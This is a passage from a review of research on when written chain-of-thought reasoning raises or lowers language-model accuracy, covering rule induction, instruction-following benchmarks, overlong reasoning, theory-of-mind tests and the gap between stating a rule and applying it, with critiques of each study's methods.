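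Four of the eight were reasoning models, and they did consistently worse on the special rules. Several pairs in the main experiment were poorly matched, such as a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. An appendix has closer comparisons for chess, and the table gives averages over six special and six normal rules.

| Model | Type | Special rules | Normal rules |
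|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 41.3% | 99.0% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 17.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Conventional | 30.6% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Reasoning | 16.8% | 97.1% |

Each special rule appeared in 150 chess records, so gaps of 14 to 24 points are too large to be chance. The grading is a bigger concern, because GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the true one and was also one of the models tested. Human graders agreed with it on all 100 descriptions they checked, but o3 had written all of those, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o was lenient with its own descriptions. Such a bias would not explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than DeepSeek-R1.

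Jin and colleagues also told GPT-4o to think step by step, and its average on the special rules rose only from 41.3% to 41.6%. They take this as a sign that trained reasoning differs from prompted reasoning. But they had instructed GPT-4o to extract the rule first and explain its reasoning afterwards. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning written after the answer barely changes accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning that comes first.

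### A model of how the errors arise

Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of corrections to a guess. If $y^*$ is the true answer and $m_k$ the guess after step $k$, then

$$m_k = m_{k-1} + \gamma_k\left[\alpha_k\,(y^* - m_{k-1}) + \varepsilon_k\right].$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how well the step addresses what is still wrong with the guess, $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in carrying the step out, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the model gives to the result. Subtracting $y^*$ from both sides shows what happens to the error $e_k = m_k - y^*$:

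$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

The model has three kinds of failure. The first is a wrong decomposition, in which a step uses a question that is irrelevant ($\alpha = 0$) and leaves the error unchanged, or misleading ($\alpha < 0$) and increases it. With $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, each step multiplies the error by 1.25, so the error roughly triples after five steps. The second is a wrong sub-step, in which the question is good but the answer adds noise. The third is a wrong final summary, which comes from stopping too early or too late.

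The paper's main theorem states that the expected squared error always falls up to some best number of steps and then rises. It fails in the simplest case. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constant and positive, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

$$E(N) = C + (b_0 - C)\,\rho^{2N}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \gamma\alpha, \qquad C = \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{1 - \rho^2},$$

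where $b_0$ is the squared error of the first guess. This moves steadily towards $C$ and never turns around. The proof assumes that the noise builds up without limit, but each good step also shrinks the noise left by earlier ones.

Reasoning could still do harm under the corrected formula. If $C$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.5, two steps reduce the squared error of a first guess from 1 to about 0.16, but raise it from 0.04 to about 0.10. Noisy reasoning therefore helps a model that starts far from the answer and hurts one whose direct answer was already close, as GPT-4o's was on the artificial grammars.

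### Where the reasoning failed and what improved it

Human annotators sorted the failed reasoning from three of the models. In every game, between 79% and 95% of failures were wrong sub-steps. The most common type was unnecessary arithmetic, which made up 40% to 61% of all failures. For a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, one model calculated the distance from b1 to i3 as about 7.28 and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within a distance of about 8. Other sub-steps failed because the model generalised from too few moves or invented a rule with no support in the record. Two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 cases before discussing them. The label "unnecessary arithmetic" is more debatable for dice and blackjack, where some of the true rules depend on whether a total is prime.

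Jin and colleagues then tried a fix for each kind of failure. They gave the model a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them. They showed it an example of reasoning in words, without arithmetic. They also set a limit of 1,000 tokens to discourage long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on the special chess rules.

| Model | No fix | Template | Sample reasoning | Token limit | All three |
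|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.3% | 16.6% | 41.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10.6% | 13.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 29.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.6% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the sample reasoning, and Grok 3 Mini and QwQ-32B did slightly better with it alone than with all three fixes. With all three, o3 overtook GPT-4o's 41.3%, but GPT-4o had no such help. The sample may also have revealed part of the answer, since it states that no maths is needed and mentions symmetry, diagonal moves and alternating colours, all of which appear in the special rules. These models could find many more of the rules with guidance, but it is unclear how much of that guidance a user could write without knowing the rules.

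### Comparing the explanations

The explanation with the most direct support is that models commit early to a wrong hypothesis. GPT-4o stayed at 80% on the vehicles, the score its imperfect rule would produce, and recovered when the prompt pointed to the licence plates. In the games, models often settled on a rule after seeing a few moves. The 2023 rule search also fits this explanation, because on MiniSCAN the rules that had passed its tests did much better than GPT-4's direct answers. A written rule can therefore be better than a direct answer if it is tested first. On MiniARC, even the tested rules did worse than direct answers, which suggests that some patterns are hard for a model to write down.

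The difficulty of putting a pattern into words probably matters most for the faces and the artificial grammars. The faces shared a description by design, and advice about letter pairs recovered only a small part of the accuracy GPT-4o lost on the grammars. But "hard to put into words" can be a vague explanation after the fact. Each grammar has an exact description, and a short program could store every letter pair in the examples. GPT-4o lacked a way to find and check those regularities in ordinary written reasoning.

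Distance from the examples has the weakest support as a main cause. Filler lowered accuracy, so distance may contribute, but it cannot explain why filler sometimes did less harm than reasoning, or why a chain of thought with the right instructions matched direct answering on the vehicles. In the chess experiment, the token limit raised o3's accuracy by 13 points and the small DeepSeek-R1's by only three, while the sample reasoning raised both by more than 20.

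### Training a model to state the rule

If wrong rules cause most errors, a model that learns to state the right ones should benefit from writing them down. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to do this in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*. The tasks combine pictures with questions that make sense only given the examples, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for.

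The researchers made training data by replacing each picture with a detailed caption and having a reasoning model solve the text version. They kept a piece of reasoning only if its answer was correct and another model judged that its stated rule matched the true one. They first trained the vision model on this reasoning and some direct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format.

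| Task | Original model, direct answer | Best of two general reasoning models of the same size | Model trained to state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in rendered scenes (CLEVR) | 53.4% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| Meaning of an arithmetic symbol | 74.8% | 79.4% | 93.1% |
| Matching pairs of images | 56.0% | 65.4% | 76.2% |
| Clock faces | 43.6% | 64.8% | 76.0% |

In image matching, training improved scores only when the prompt included examples from which to infer a rule. With one to five examples, the trained model scored 76% to 82%, while the original stayed below 55%. Without examples, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, 64.2% against 67.7%.

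The new model was trained on this kind of task and also learned to state a rule first, so its results combine the effects of two changes. Comparing it with a model trained on the same tasks to answer directly would separate them. Li and colleagues also left out tasks that the original model already did well, where direct answers would be hardest to beat. Even so, the general reasoning models' results fit the idea that the quality of the stated rule matters. These models improved on the original model's direct answers in all four tasks, but the model trained on checked rules did better still. On another CLEVR test, the two general reasoning models got only 16.6% and 10.6% right, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older and larger model that answered directly, got 34.4%.

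## Lower accuracy when the rule or instruction is given

Written reasoning can lower accuracy even when the prompt already states the rule or contains every fact the answer needs. In a test of how well models follow simple writing instructions, asking for a chain of thought made 12 of 13 models less accurate, and accuracy across all 13 fell by about six points on average. Models with built-in reasoning lost less. In some experiments, longer reasoning also lowered accuracy, most clearly when Claude models answered easy questions padded with irrelevant detail. In other experiments, output limits and faulty answer extraction may explain part of the loss.

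### A rule against commas

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a magazine advertisement for a hotel-booking product. The model had to repeat the request first and use no commas. When it answered directly, it repeated the request up to the ban on commas, wrote the advertisement without commas, and passed both checks.

With reasoning, Claude first wrote that it should avoid commas. It then repeated one more sentence of the prompt, which began "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please repeat". The comma in that sentence made the response fail, although the advertisement itself had no commas.

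Claude restated the rule a few lines before breaking it, so it had not forgotten it. It broke the rule by copying more of the prompt than the direct answer did. The prompt asked for "the exact entire request above", and it is debatable whether that includes the sentence making the demand.

Another case looks like a scoring problem. Claude was told to write a haiku in Italian without commas, and its poem had none, but Li and colleagues counted the response as a failure because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. If the software scored other responses this way, the benchmark overstates how much reasoning lowers accuracy. Reasoning also helped Claude follow some format rules. When told to end a cover letter with an exact phrase, Claude added a full stop if it answered directly but left it out if it first reasoned about the instruction.

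### Accuracy on two sets of instructions

The comma rule comes from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. A program can check each constraint. The second benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions that combine constraints, so that one may apply only if another does. Its responses are scored by programs and a language model. On both benchmarks, the score is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think about the constraints before answering.

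| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, chain of thought | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

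Accuracy declined in every case except Mixtral on IFEval. For most of these models, built-in reasoning lowered accuracy less than prompted reasoning. With its thinking mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval and 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and 71.1%, slightly below V3 on both, though the two models also differ in training.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed that difference by switching thinking on and off in Qwen3 models of several sizes. Their IFEval scores fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 points with thinking on, but the pass-or-fail result changed for 10% to 20% of prompts. For example, if the result changes for 15% of prompts and the score falls by two points, 6.5% of prompts have gone from fail to pass and 8.5% from pass to fail.

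Thinking improved accuracy on rules that require planning across the whole response, such as total counts and overall structure, and lowered it on rules that require an exact form at one spot. Senthil Kumar drew up these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the division less convincing. However, four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern, even though thinking raised their overall scores. Thinking also changed the length of the final answers, and comparing answers of similar length removed much, but not all, of the loss on exact-form rules.

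### Attention to the words of the rule

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraint. To measure this, they had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint. If $C$ is the set of marked tokens and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ while the model writes token $t$, then the constraint attention is

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

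They averaged this over the tokens of the final answer, $\mathcal{A}$, and subtracted the chain-of-thought value from the direct one:

$$\Delta\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{direct}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{direct}}} \alpha^{(l,t)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{CoT}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{CoT}}} \alpha^{(l,t)}.$$

The difference was positive in most cases, meaning that the models paid less attention to the constraint after reasoning.

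Some drop in attention to the constraint is unavoidable, because the attention weights over all earlier tokens sum to one. A model that spread its attention evenly over a 50-token prompt would give each token 0.02. After 200 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.004, and the constraint's tokens would lose no more than the rest of the prompt. The measure also leaves out attention to a copy of the rule in the reasoning, such as Claude's note to itself about commas.

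The average drop was larger where reasoning did harm than where it helped. This is more informative, but it is still a correlation, and the published measurements come from two models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. If extra text diluted the rule, longer reasoning should also do more harm. But across 13 models and both benchmarks, the correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score stayed between −0.18 and 0.15.

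### Counting the answers that change

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% with direct answers to 41.9% with a chain of thought.

| | Chain of thought right | Chain of thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer right** | 1,511 | 750 |
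| **Direct answer wrong** | 512 | 1,410 |

The chain of thought turned 750 right answers wrong, about a third of the model's correct direct answers, and turned 512 wrong answers right. The net loss was 238 answers, or 5.7 points. Anyone who could tell in advance which questions benefit, and used a chain of thought only on those, would gain 12 points over direct answering. No such gain would be possible if the same fall had come from 238 harmed answers and none helped.

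The table has an error somewhere, because its counts imply accuracies of 54.1% and 48.4%, but the difference is still 5.7 points. If reasoning were equally likely to help or harm, a net loss of 238 out of 1,262 changes would be 6.7 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation. MedGemma changed its answer 59.1% of the time when the researchers merely reordered the options. A prompt with the question and options but no request for reasoning scored 43.0%, almost as low as the chain-of-thought prompt. When the prompt included three worked examples, chain of thought scored higher than direct answering, 40.8% against 35.7%.

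Answer extraction may have added to the loss. The software stopped each response at 256 tokens and took the first valid answer it found. In one case, the model correctly called colchicine effective for acute gout, but the software recorded allopurinol, option A. In the two other failures that Sadanandan and Behzadan print with their options, the software also recorded A, the first option the model discussed. They report that the software found no answer in only 2.1% of chain-of-thought responses, but that figure would not include responses where it picked up the wrong letter. The result therefore applies to MedGemma-4B with these prompts and limits, and is weak evidence about medical reasoning in larger models.

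### Easy questions with distracting details

Comparing reasoning with direct answers doesn't show whether *more* reasoning does more harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where it does. Their simplest task is to count fruits, and the answer is always two. The prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and ask how many fruits you have.

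Hard questions attract longer reasoning, so a plain correlation between length and error proves little. The researchers used two designs to deal with this:

- **Natural length.** The model answered each question five times without a set budget. The researchers ranked the five responses by length and compared accuracy at each rank. Every question appears once at each rank, so hard questions cannot collect among the longest responses. But a response may still be long because the model has already become confused.
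- **Set budget.** The researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning, or turned it off where possible. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning on average, though the match was loose. Since the researchers chose the budget, a fall in accuracy here is better evidence that extra reasoning causes errors.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probabilities | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both designs | Stable with set budgets, slight fall at natural length | With five distractors, fell from 70% to 30% at natural length, but not with set budgets |
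| Counting, with Python code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with set budgets, less at natural length | Rose with set budgets, mixed at natural length | No clear change |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Mixed with set budgets, fell at natural length | Mostly noisy with set budgets, fell at natural length | Fell, most sharply at natural length |

Claude's drop in accuracy on the counting questions is the best evidence that longer responses do harm, because it appears in both designs. The transcripts show Claude considering the simple answer and then returning to the distractors. R1's accuracy dropped much more, but only when response length was natural, so its long responses may have been a result of confusion rather than the cause.

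OpenAI's models mostly ignored the distractors but misjudged questions that resembled famous problems. In one question, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are (one). With set budgets, o3 became more accurate when the researchers added irrelevant puzzles, apparently because these hid the question's resemblance to the birthday paradox.

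In a prediction task that gave no rule, the models estimated a student's grade from habits such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but with larger reasoning budgets it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, while Qwen3-32B improved. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades largely removed the problem, because the models could look for the most similar student.

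The logic-grid puzzles supply every clue needed. Their solutions are short compared with the long procedures in which models lose their place. Even the largest grid should take only about 6,400 tokens to solve, and the limit was 16,000. In the shortest responses, the model worked through the clues in order, while in the longest it often tried every arrangement and reconsidered earlier deductions.

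Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant information, the same models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A similar question about length arises with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. In the hardest, HiToM, models read a story about people moving objects and answer questions such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks the pumpkin is, with up to four layers of belief.

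Reasoning models did better on one benchmark, did worse in every paired comparison on another, and had mixed results on HiToM. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's HiToM accuracy from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6% to 68.0%. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Questions with more layers had longer responses and more errors, so this pattern alone cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

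Two experiments controlled the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. On a simpler benchmark, changing o3's reasoning effort made almost no difference.

These gains are large, but they may not show that longer thinking misled the models. The researchers limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's errors clustered in exactly that range. A model that hit the limit might never have given an answer. Stopping it earlier and forcing an answer would then raise the score even if its reasoning was sound. This explanation fits the result for Qwen3-32B on HiToM, where the best limit was 2,000 tokens, just below the maximum. Counting the responses that ended without an answer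 would show whether the explanation is right.

The multiple-choice options in HiToM also lowered the reasoning models' accuracy. Removing them raised R1 from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%. When given options, the reasoning models often looked for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. A moderate amount of reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 66.5% to 72.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

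### Models from 2026

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and later models may not fail on the same tasks. Newer models still lose accuracy on some other tasks. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it on the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench*, and the software read its answers without problems. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with or without thinking on four tasks where it was close to perfect.

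The evidence from brainteasers is weaker. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that people should find easy, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4. But it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and Claude's by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase.

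Each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. With three runs, a fall of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15. Across 20 categories and two models, a few falls of that size could easily be due to chance. The study also compares thinking with no thinking, not longer with shorter thinking, so it cannot show that thinking too long led models to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

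### Choosing when and where to reason

Li and colleagues tried four ways to repair the harm on IFEval. The averages below are calculated from their scores for 13 models.

| Method | Average accuracy | Models that beat their own direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 63.8% | – |
| Chain of thought | 58.2% | 1 |
| Chain of thought, with corrected examples in the prompt | 49.3% | 2 |
| Chain of thought, then the model reviews its answer | 62.4% | 7 |
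| The model decides whether to reason | 57.5% | 1 |
| A trained classifier decides whether to reason | 63.1% | 3 |

On average, none of the four methods beat answering directly. The classifier came closest, but the researchers had to train a separate one for each model and tested it on only half the prompts. It may have done well mostly by choosing direct answers. When models decided for themselves whether to reason, they chose to reason too often, and three Llama models scored exactly the same as with a chain of thought. Mixtral's score fell sharply under this method, which lowers the average by about two points.

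Having a model review the answer it gave after reasoning worked well for some stronger models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for direct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B to 74.3%, compared with 63.6%. Review requires a second call to the model, and it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. The researchers did not try reviewing a direct answer, which might have worked as well without reasoning beforehand.

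Another option is to reason about the plan but not about each step. For *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one Qwen3 model plans and others carry out subtasks such as web searches. Turning on thinking only in the planner raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 20% to 55%. Turning it on only in the other models raised accuracy to 25%, and slightly lowered it on two of the five benchmarks. Thinking added 0.6 seconds per question in the planner, compared with 6.1 seconds in the other models. The gain may come from better planning, but the planner also combines the results into a final answer.

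### Limiting the reasoning and checking the result

Gong and colleagues found that the best reasoning length differed between models and benchmarks, so a fixed limit needs tuning. They also tried stopping a model once it had written "wait" more than a set number of times, since the word usually signals renewed doubt. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, which only matches its score without reasoning. On the other two benchmarks, the effects were mostly small, and one model lost 2.9 points. Hiding the answer options until the model had finished reasoning helped on HiToM but not on the others, where many open-ended questions have reasonable answers that are not among the options.

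Restating the rule just before the answer takes little compute and would address the loss of attention that Li and colleagues propose as an explanation, but none of their four repairs tests this alone. It may not be enough, since Claude restated the ban on commas in its reasoning for the hotel advertisement and still broke it. A fair test would insert the exact wording of the rule after the reasoning and change nothing else.

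For a format rule, a program can check the output without relying on the model's attention. One line of code can find a comma, and the user can then ask for a new answer. A user could also generate one answer with reasoning and one without, then keep one that passes. In the earlier example, where thinking fixed 6.5% of responses and spoiled 8.5%, this would score 6.5 points higher than direct answering. The checker has to encode the rule correctly, though, and a program that scanned the reasoning along with the answer would have rejected the Italian haiku. A format checker also cannot measure whether the advertisement is good. For a medical question, a program can confirm that the model chose one of the four letters, but not that it chose the right drug.

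## Whether models understand the rules they state, and how to read their reasoning

A model may state a rule correctly but be unable to apply it, and a model that can do both may still have reached a given answer in some other way. Researchers disagree about whether failures to apply a stated rule show missing understanding, a split between explaining and doing, or ordinary errors of execution. No single account fits all the evidence, but some failures become less common when the prompt only restates something the model already knows. Written reasoning only partly shows how a model reached its answer, and it often leaves out things that changed the answer. When the reasoning contains a definite rule, the best check is whether that rule predicts the model's answers on new inputs.

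### Stating a rule, applying it and using it

In the earlier example, the rule was "keep the first item" and the list was [7, 4, 9, 2]. Saying that a model "knows" this rule could mean that it can state the rule, that it can apply the rule to new lists, or that it used the rule to get its answer for this list. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

| The only true claim | What the model does |
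|---|---|
| It can state the rule | It writes "keep the first item" but returns the smallest number, [2], and does the same on most other lists |
| It can apply the rule | It returns the first item of almost any list, but it describes the rule as "keep the smallest item", and this time it copied [7] from a suggestion in the prompt |
| The rule produced this answer | It returns [7] because 7 comes first, but it describes the rule as "keep the smallest item" and fails on most longer lists |

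A grader can check whether a model has stated a rule correctly by reading it, and whether the model can apply the rule by scoring its answers to new inputs. To find out what produced a particular answer, an experimenter has to change something, for instance by removing a suggestion from the prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

### Failed application as missing understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model which defines a concept correctly and then misuses it has not understood it. Qiu and colleagues made a similar conjecture about GPT-4 in 2023, but Mancoridis and colleagues define the idea formally.

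They start from the way exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and will write faulty haikus that all have the same fault. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. Let an interpretation $f$ label every relevant example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

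$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who gets every question in $S$ right must therefore have the right concept. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and so could answer the same questions correctly with the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly answers that the word doesn't rhyme.

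The researchers' benchmark covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and uses the definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write examples that met constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The published "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers after a correct definition. The researchers doubled it for classification because guessing gets half the answers right, but the figures in the table are not doubled.

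| Task | Published rate, all models | Wrong answers, all models | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | 36% | 52% |

Trained reasoning brought no consistent benefit. DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better than V3 at classifying and clearly worse at editing.

A second test checked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken concept or no stable concept. Each model wrote an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, judged which it was. Across nine models, the judgment contradicted the original answer about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning models were therefore more self-consistent, even where they were not more accurate.

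*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the keystone assumption. Students often memorise definitions they can't use, so a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. Its author also objects that the benchmark has no human baseline. Both objections are sound, but the missing baseline is more serious, because the claim that no person would make these combinations of errors rests on examples rather than data from people. The post wrongly halves the rates for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only the classification rate. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

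Mancoridis and colleagues tried to meet the first objection by requiring correct classifications as well as a definition, and reported only modest gains. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would pass only 35% of the time.

### The same test on grid puzzles

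*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted this design to puzzles from ARC. Besides solving a puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a Python program, judge five input-output pairs, create a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles but passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

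In the study's most quoted result, a model's program and its response on another test agreed in only 21.1% of the puzzles where the program was correct but the response was wrong. Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly, but agreement in these cases is low almost by definition, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong response. The two probably agreed at times because a program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and such a program can still fail on other inputs. The share of responses that were wrong after a correct program would better measure how often models contradict themselves.

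In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Asking five different kinds of question once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking a single kind of question five times did so in 20.2%. Most of the failures would therefore have turned up without varying the kind of question. Each test also ran in a new conversation, so GPT-5.4 could not see its own program and had to work out the rule again. Much of the contradiction may just be variation from one attempt to the next.

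### Separate pathways for explaining and executing

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, proposes that models explain procedures and carry them out through different internal pathways. He calls this separation "computational split-brain syndrome". In his main example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, yet both could describe exactly how to compare decimals.

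Zhang makes three claims:

- **Representation.** A model's internal code for a symbol averages over all the contexts in which the symbol appears. "9.11" can be a decimal or a software version, and the mixture interferes with arithmetic.
- **Computation.** The feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation after attention has gathered information from the others, cannot carry out exact symbolic operations and can only approximate them.
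- **Disconnection.** Training to predict the next token contains nothing that makes a learned description of a procedure control its execution.

Zhang measured wrong answers on arithmetic and logic tasks and analyzed internal representations. To show that explanations and executions are separate, he uses t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data as points on a flat map. He acknowledges that such a map may miss relevant structure. Even a clean separation on the map would show only that the two kinds of text have different representations, and one could still influence the other.

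Zhang argues that reliable execution is impossible and that the problem will persist at any scale, but the study does not measure either claim. The theoretical analysis covers one type of feed-forward network, and the study excludes tools and explicit reasoning. Zhang expects reasoning models to face similar limits but leaves testing this to future work.

His own example also suggests that the pathways can connect. When Claude used the same two numbers to illustrate the procedure, it compared them digit by digit and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. Writing out the procedure led Claude to the right answer, which it had not given when asked directly.

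### Limited execution by a system that grasps the rule

Someone who forgets to carry a 1 while multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand can still understand multiplication. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test about beliefs because of how the question is worded, and a model may fail because of the answer format. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that critics often set problems that most people could not reason through without mistakes either.

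This defence can excuse any failure unless its proponents say in advance what would count against it. They can make it testable by predicting that errors will fall when the task demands less work or precision.

In forecasting, models are clearly better at explaining what to do than at doing it. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, had models explain how background information should affect a forecast and then produce the numbers. For instance, if a series drops to zero during maintenance, the forecast should ignore the zeros and continue the earlier trend. Models often gave a correct explanation without improving the forecast, a failure the researchers call the "Execution Gap". This failure was common in small models and did not disappear entirely in the largest ones.

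The size of this gap depends on the threshold for success. In the main analysis, a model counted as applying its explanation only if background information cut its forecast error by at least half in the affected period, so a 40% reduction counted as a failure. The gap therefore includes both forecasts that didn't use the explanation and forecasts that used it imprecisely. Showing models past examples of the task cut the forecast error by more than 25%, even for the strongest models, as expected under the limited-execution account.

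### How much of the gap prompting can recover

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether helping models apply what they know could close this kind of gap. Explicit theory of mind means recognising what someone believes, and applied theory of mind means using that belief to predict or evaluate what the person does. For example, suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off. A model may correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is off, but then predict that the shopper will complain to the staff instead of paying.

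On the SimpleToM benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. The applied questions ask the model to predict or judge behaviour, and each has two options, so guessing would score 50%. Random slips cannot explain a score this far below chance, so the model must have systematically favoured the wrong option, as it would if it predicted behaviour from the facts of the story and ignored what the character knew. On many of these questions, a majority vote would make the wrong answer more likely.

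The researchers tried reminding the model of the character's mental state, showing it related questions with answers, and briefly training a small set of extra parameters on those questions and answers. The table gives Llama's results. In the last row, the figure for judging behaviour is derived from the other two.

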